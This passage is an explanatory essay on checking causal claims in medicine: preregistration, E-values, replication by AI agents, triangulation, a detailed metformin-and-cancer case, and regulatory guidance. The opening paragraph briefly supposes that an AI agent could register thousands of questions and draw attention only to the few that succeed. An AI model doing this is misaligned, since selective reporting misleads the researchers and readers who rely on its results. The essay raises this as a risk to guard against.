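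Preregistration means publishing the question, data, method and threshold before seeing the result. It prevents researchers from presenting the best of many attempts as their original plan. But when the data are public and an analysis takes half an hour, a researcher can run it first and register it afterwards. An agent could also register all 10,000 questions and draw attention to the few that succeed. Registration is therefore most useful alongside a complete log of what was run. The databases could help provide that log. For example, Hemani and colleagues noticed a massive increase in searches per user on their platform, which they see as a possible sign that people are hunting for positive results.

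### Using the speed for checks

The same speed makes it easier to look for errors. An agent could run negative controls on every submission before an editor reads it, such as the age and sex checks missing from the retracted vitamin D study.

Agents could also help with sensitivity analysis, which asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result. A common measure is the E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1 (a ratio below 1 is first inverted), it is

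E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The first sildenafil study's ratio of 0.31 inverts to 3.2, which gives an E-value of about 5.9. To explain away the result, a confounder would need a risk ratio of at least 5.9 with both sildenafil use and Alzheimer's, or a larger one with either if its association with the other were weaker. The calculation is easy, but somebody has to think of possible confounders. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), four language models all produced reasonable candidates for four published studies. For a study of smoking and lung scarring, the candidates included dust at work and genetic susceptibility, neither of which the original researchers had measured. Judging whether any candidate is strong enough still requires data or people who know the patients.

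Replication may benefit most from AI agents. At $3.60 each, rerunning the roughly 16,000 Mendelian randomisation papers published by mid-2025 would cost less than $60,000, if an agent could handle them all. Wei and colleagues tried a small replication, using MR-MAS to retest three doubtful findings from MRAgent. MR-MAS found no effect for any of the three when it prepared the data itself, but it reproduced two of them when it used the same prepared data as MRAgent. The disagreement came partly from the choice of data and partly from how each system interpreted its results, so a replication that reused the original data would have missed the part caused by the choice of data.

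## How can the three methods check one another?

Triangulation, which compares methods whose likely biases differ, is a stronger check than rerunning an analysis because agreement between the methods is hard to explain by any one bias. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) sets minimum conditions for it. The methods must address the same causal question, and researchers must allow for differences in how long, and at what age, people were exposed. Researchers must also state each method's main biases and, where possible, the direction in which each would push the result.

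### When agreement counts

In the earlier example, a network search produced a shortlist of 100 drugs, two of which work. An analysis of insurance claims favours both, along with 30 useless drugs that healthier people tend to take. A second analysis of the same claims will probably favour the same 32, because the people taking the useless ones are still healthier. Suppose a genetic test supports both working drugs and wrongly supports one in ten useless ones, regardless of who takes them. Applying it to the 32 would leave the two working drugs and about three others, raising the share that work from 6% to 40%.

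Changing only the statistical method does not provide an independent check. Matching, weighting and ordinary regression will all be wrong in much the same way if the claims data do not record smoking, and Lawlor and colleagues do not count agreement among such methods as triangulation. A causal discovery algorithm run on the same data would also lack the information on smoking.

Two analyses of one dataset can still check each other if their main biases differ. In a cohort, for example, smoking may confound an ordinary comparison but should have little influence on which genetic variants people inherited. But both analyses would use the same diagnoses, and *Triangulation in biomedical research*, a 2025 commentary, warns that misclassified outcomes in one data source can bias several methods in the same direction.

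Agreement is most informative when the biases point in opposite directions. On a logarithmic scale,

estimate = true effect + bias + random error

Suppose two studies are so large that random error hardly matters. One gives a hazard ratio of 0.70 but probably exaggerates the benefit, because healthier people take the drug. The other gives 0.85 but probably understates the benefit, because many participants stopped taking their tablets. If both guesses about the bias are right, the true ratio lies between 0.70 and 0.85. If both studies exaggerate the benefit, the true ratio could be anything above 0.85, including 1.

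These guesses are easy to adjust once the results are known, so *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary approaches in advance instead of collecting whatever studies already exist.

### Metformin and cancer

Metformin is the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes. In 2005, researchers in Tayside, Scotland, reported 23% less cancer among people who took it, and a later meta-analysis estimated a 31% reduction in cancer cases or deaths. Laboratory studies seemed to explain why, but *New evidence* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) notes that many used doses giving 10 to 100 times the concentration a patient could reach.

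Many other studies of patient records agreed. *Metformin and cancer in type 2 diabetes*, a 2017 review of 46 studies, found that 18 of 21 estimates for all cancers combined favoured metformin. But 13 of the studies used the same British database and eight used the same Taiwanese one, and many shared the same mistakes.

Samy Suissa and Laurent Azoulay had identified these mistakes in a 2012 review of 24 influential studies. Keys, Hallas and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Suissa, summarise the findings in *Emerging uncertainty on the anti-aging potential of metformin*. Thirteen studies counted immortal time in metformin's favour. Nine did not make sure that people with and without cancer had the same amount of time in which to be prescribed the drug. Three compared metformin with drugs that doctors usually add later, when diabetes is more advanced. All of these errors make metformin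 look protective.

Most people with type 2 diabetes eventually take metformin, so comparisons with people who never took it are also skewed by the many who died before they could start.

Finding a bias does not prove that it produced the whole result. Suissa (2012), in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, cites two studies that classified the time before treatment correctly. One found a rate ratio of 1.23 for prostate cancer (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.52), and the other found ratios between 0.8 and 1.3 for ten cancers. But these studies used different patients from most of the earlier ones, so the difference in patients could also explain the disagreement.

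Dickerman, García-Albéniz and colleagues removed that doubt in *Evaluating metformin strategies for cancer prevention* (2023) by analysing one set of British records in several ways. Their target-trial emulation found almost no difference in cancer risk between people with diabetes who started metformin and those who did not. When they applied the older methods to the same records, metformin again looked strongly protective.

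Genetic studies have had more trouble, because nobody is sure how metformin works. *Genetically proxied glucose-lowering drug target perturbation and risk of cancer* (2023) left it out of an analysis of diabetes drugs for this reason. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Putative Metformin Targets on Cancer Outcomes*, considered 11 genes for its possible targets and found a usable instrument for only two. One instrument, a variant near PRKAG1, was associated with less colorectal cancer, but not with less breast, prostate, lung or endometrial cancer. PRKAG1 codes for part of AMPK, an enzyme that metformin activates.

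The colorectal estimate is an odds ratio of 0.74 for each 1 mmol/mol reduction in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. Metformin typically lowers HbA1c by about 10 of these units, so a literal reading would give

0.74 ^ 10 = 0.05

or 95% lower odds of colorectal cancer, which is not credible. The variant may act through a neighbouring gene, and Shen and colleagues lacked the data for a colocalisation analysis.

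Chen, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Genetic effect of metformin use on risk of cancers*, instead used variants associated with taking metformin. Their odds ratio for one type of breast cancer was 0.017, a reduction of 98%. They had tested 26 cancers, and the p-value of 0.008 would not survive a Bonferroni correction. The same variants also predicted higher fasting blood sugar, the opposite of what metformin does. They probably identify people prone to diabetes, who are then prescribed the drug:

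variants → diabetes → metformin

The largest trial, MA.32, randomly assigned 3,649 people with high-risk breast cancer but no diabetes to metformin or a placebo. It began enrolling in 2010, two years before Suissa and Azoulay's review. The ASCO Post's *metformin vs placebo in patients with high risk operable breast cancer* reports that metformin made no difference in the main analysis, which covered the 2,533 patients whose tumours had hormone receptors. The tablets were evidently active, since *Effect of metformin versus placebo on metabolic factors* reports that patients taking them lost weight and their metabolic health improved.

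An older trial, UKPDS, tested metformin in overweight people with newly diagnosed diabetes. *From diabetes to tumor growth*, a 2026 review, gives the trial's figures for cancer deaths.

| Evidence | Estimate (95% interval) | Question it answered | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early studies, pooled | Relative risk 0.69 (0.61–0.79) | Do metformin users have less cancer than other people with diabetes? | Whether the drug or the counting of time made the difference |
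| Dickerman and colleagues | Risk difference over six years −0.2 points (−1.6 to 1.3) | Does starting metformin prevent cancer in people with diabetes? | Effects that take longer than six years; unrecorded confounders |
| Shen and colleagues | Odds ratio for colorectal cancer 0.74 (0.63–0.87) | Does a lifelong difference in one possible target alter the risk? | Metformin's other effects; the role of neighbouring genes |
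| Xu and colleagues | Odds ratio for breast cancer 0.99 (0.96–1.02) | Does a lifelong difference in another part of AMPK alter the risk? | Metformin's other effects; whether it helps patients who have cancer |
| UKPDS | Relative risk of cancer death 0.71 (0.29–1.76) | Does metformin prevent cancer deaths in new diabetes? | Any moderate effect, since only 34 people died of cancer |
| MA.32 | Hazard ratio 1.01 (0.84–1.21) | Does metformin prevent recurrence, new cancers or death after breast cancer? | Prevention of a first cancer; effects in people with diabetes |

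For breast cancer, the emulation, the genetic studies of metformin's targets and the trial all point to little or no effect. Confounding could bias the emulation, and pleiotropy could bias the genetic studies, but neither is likely to affect the trial. The agreement is incomplete, because the trial tested metformin as a treatment while the others looked at prevention. A benefit as large as the early studies reported now looks very unlikely, but a modest one remains possible, since the emulation's interval includes up to 16 fewer cancers of any kind per 1,000 people over six years.

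For colorectal cancer, the methods give different results. The emulation found almost no effect, but Shen and colleagues point out that these tumours often take more than 15 years to develop. They also cite small trials in which metformin reduced the recurrence of polyps, from which the cancer can grow. They call for large randomised prevention trials. A colocalisation analysis would be much cheaper and should come first, because it could show that the genetic result is unrelated to AMPK.

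### An order of use in a drug programme

If an AI system proposes that blocking a certain protein would treat a disease, it makes sense to run the cheap tests first, provided that each can fail for reasons the others do not share.

| Stage | Question | Result that should stop the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Causal discovery and perturbation experiments | Does altering the protein change the disease process in the relevant human cells? | No effect, or a harmful one, at any dose a patient could take |
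| Mendelian randomisation and colocalisation | Do people born with less of the protein have less of the disease? | A strong, valid instrument rules out a worthwhile benefit, or points to serious harm |
| Target-trial emulation, if a related drug is in use | Do patients who start that drug do better than similar patients who start another? | A sound comparison rules out a worthwhile benefit, or finds serious harm |
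| Randomised trials | Does the new drug help the intended patients? | An early trial shows that the drug does not affect its target, or a later one crosses a limit for futility or harm set in advance |

The discovery algorithm only chooses which experiments to run, and the experiments decide which target goes forward.

A negative result should stop the programme only if the test could have detected a useful effect. In the 2023 genetic study that left out metformin, the instruments for GLP-1 drugs could reliably detect only odds ratios of 2.2 or more per unit of blood-sugar lowering. A null result from such a weak test is little evidence against a drug that might prevent a fifth of cases. If no usable instrument exists, as for most of metformin's possible targets, the company has to go ahead without genetic evidence and should be less confident.

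Researchers should check a positive result for bias and for whether it addresses the same question as the planned trial. The genetic evidence on lipoprotein(a) and the semaglutide emulations mostly concerned who develops a disease, while the trials tested treatment in people who already had it. A company that finds this mismatch should look for evidence on progression, or design its trial for people who are not yet ill.

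If the genetic and emulation results differ, the next study should test the bias most likely to explain the difference. For example, if an emulation's result is favourable but its negative control fails, researchers should find a better comparison group before anyone pays for a trial.

Before it starts, the company should write down which results would make it stop, because a team that has spent years on a target can usually find a reason to continue. In MA.32, the investigators declared futility for patients whose tumours lacked hormone receptors after an interim analysis. Researchers remained enthusiastic about metformin after the 2012 review, and Keys and colleagues count more than 300 registered trials of it as a cancer treatment. When researchers pooled 22 such trials, with 5,943 participants, the hazard ratio for death was 0.98.

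### What regulators and assessors accept

Regulators pay little attention to how a company finds its target. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but it excludes drug discovery. Under the guidance, companies should define the question and the model's exact role, judge the risk of a wrong answer, then plan, carry out and document tests of whether the model is credible for that role. The guidance sets no general accuracy threshold.

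The European Medicines Agency (EMA) took a similar view in a 2024 paper. It considers the regulatory risk of AI in drug discovery low, because a poor model mainly harms the company that relies on it. But if the results are part of the evidence for approval, the company has to meet the usual standards for laboratory research. In January 2026 the two agencies published ten joint principles, which include a clear role for each model, documented data and monitoring over time. The principles are general and don't specify what evidence would show that a model has found a cause.

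In separate guidance from 2023 on real-world evidence, which comes from routine records and similar sources, the FDA asks companies to discuss such studies with it early, fix the protocol and analysis plan before running the analysis, and make patient-level data available. The guidance does not specify when a study without randomisation is enough to prove that a drug works. According to *R WE ready for reimbursement*, major regulators and the health-technology assessors who advise health systems on which treatments to pay for now endorse target-trial emulation as a preferred framework for comparing treatments. Their endorsement covers the study design but does not establish that a company's data include the important confounders.

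ICH M14, which an international council of regulators and drug companies adopted in September 2025, sets common standards for using such data to study the safety of medicines. Under the guideline, researchers should check that a data source suits the question, write a protocol, validate how they identify treatments and outcomes, and plan for bias and missing data. Because it covers safety, it does not settle whether such studies can establish a benefit.

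Agencies mostly use real-world evidence to support trials. The FDA and EMA approved 27 applications for multiple myeloma drugs between January 2021 and April 2025, and 12 of them used real-world evidence. Eight of the 12 used it to describe how patients fared under existing care, and four used it to compare patients in a trial that had no control group with patients outside the trial. Ten of the 12 were for patients who had already had at least three lines of treatment, for whom randomised trials are hard to run. The FDA judged the outside data inadequate in a 2021 application for the cell therapy Abecma, partly because follow-up and the assessment of patients' responses differed from the trial's.

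Between 2016 and 2023, 129 of 147 economic evaluations submitted to French assessors included at least one real-world study, most often to describe the patients, check a model's forecasts or identify the treatments in current use. The assessors rejected about 8% of those evaluations for major flaws in method, including comparisons with patients from outside the trial.
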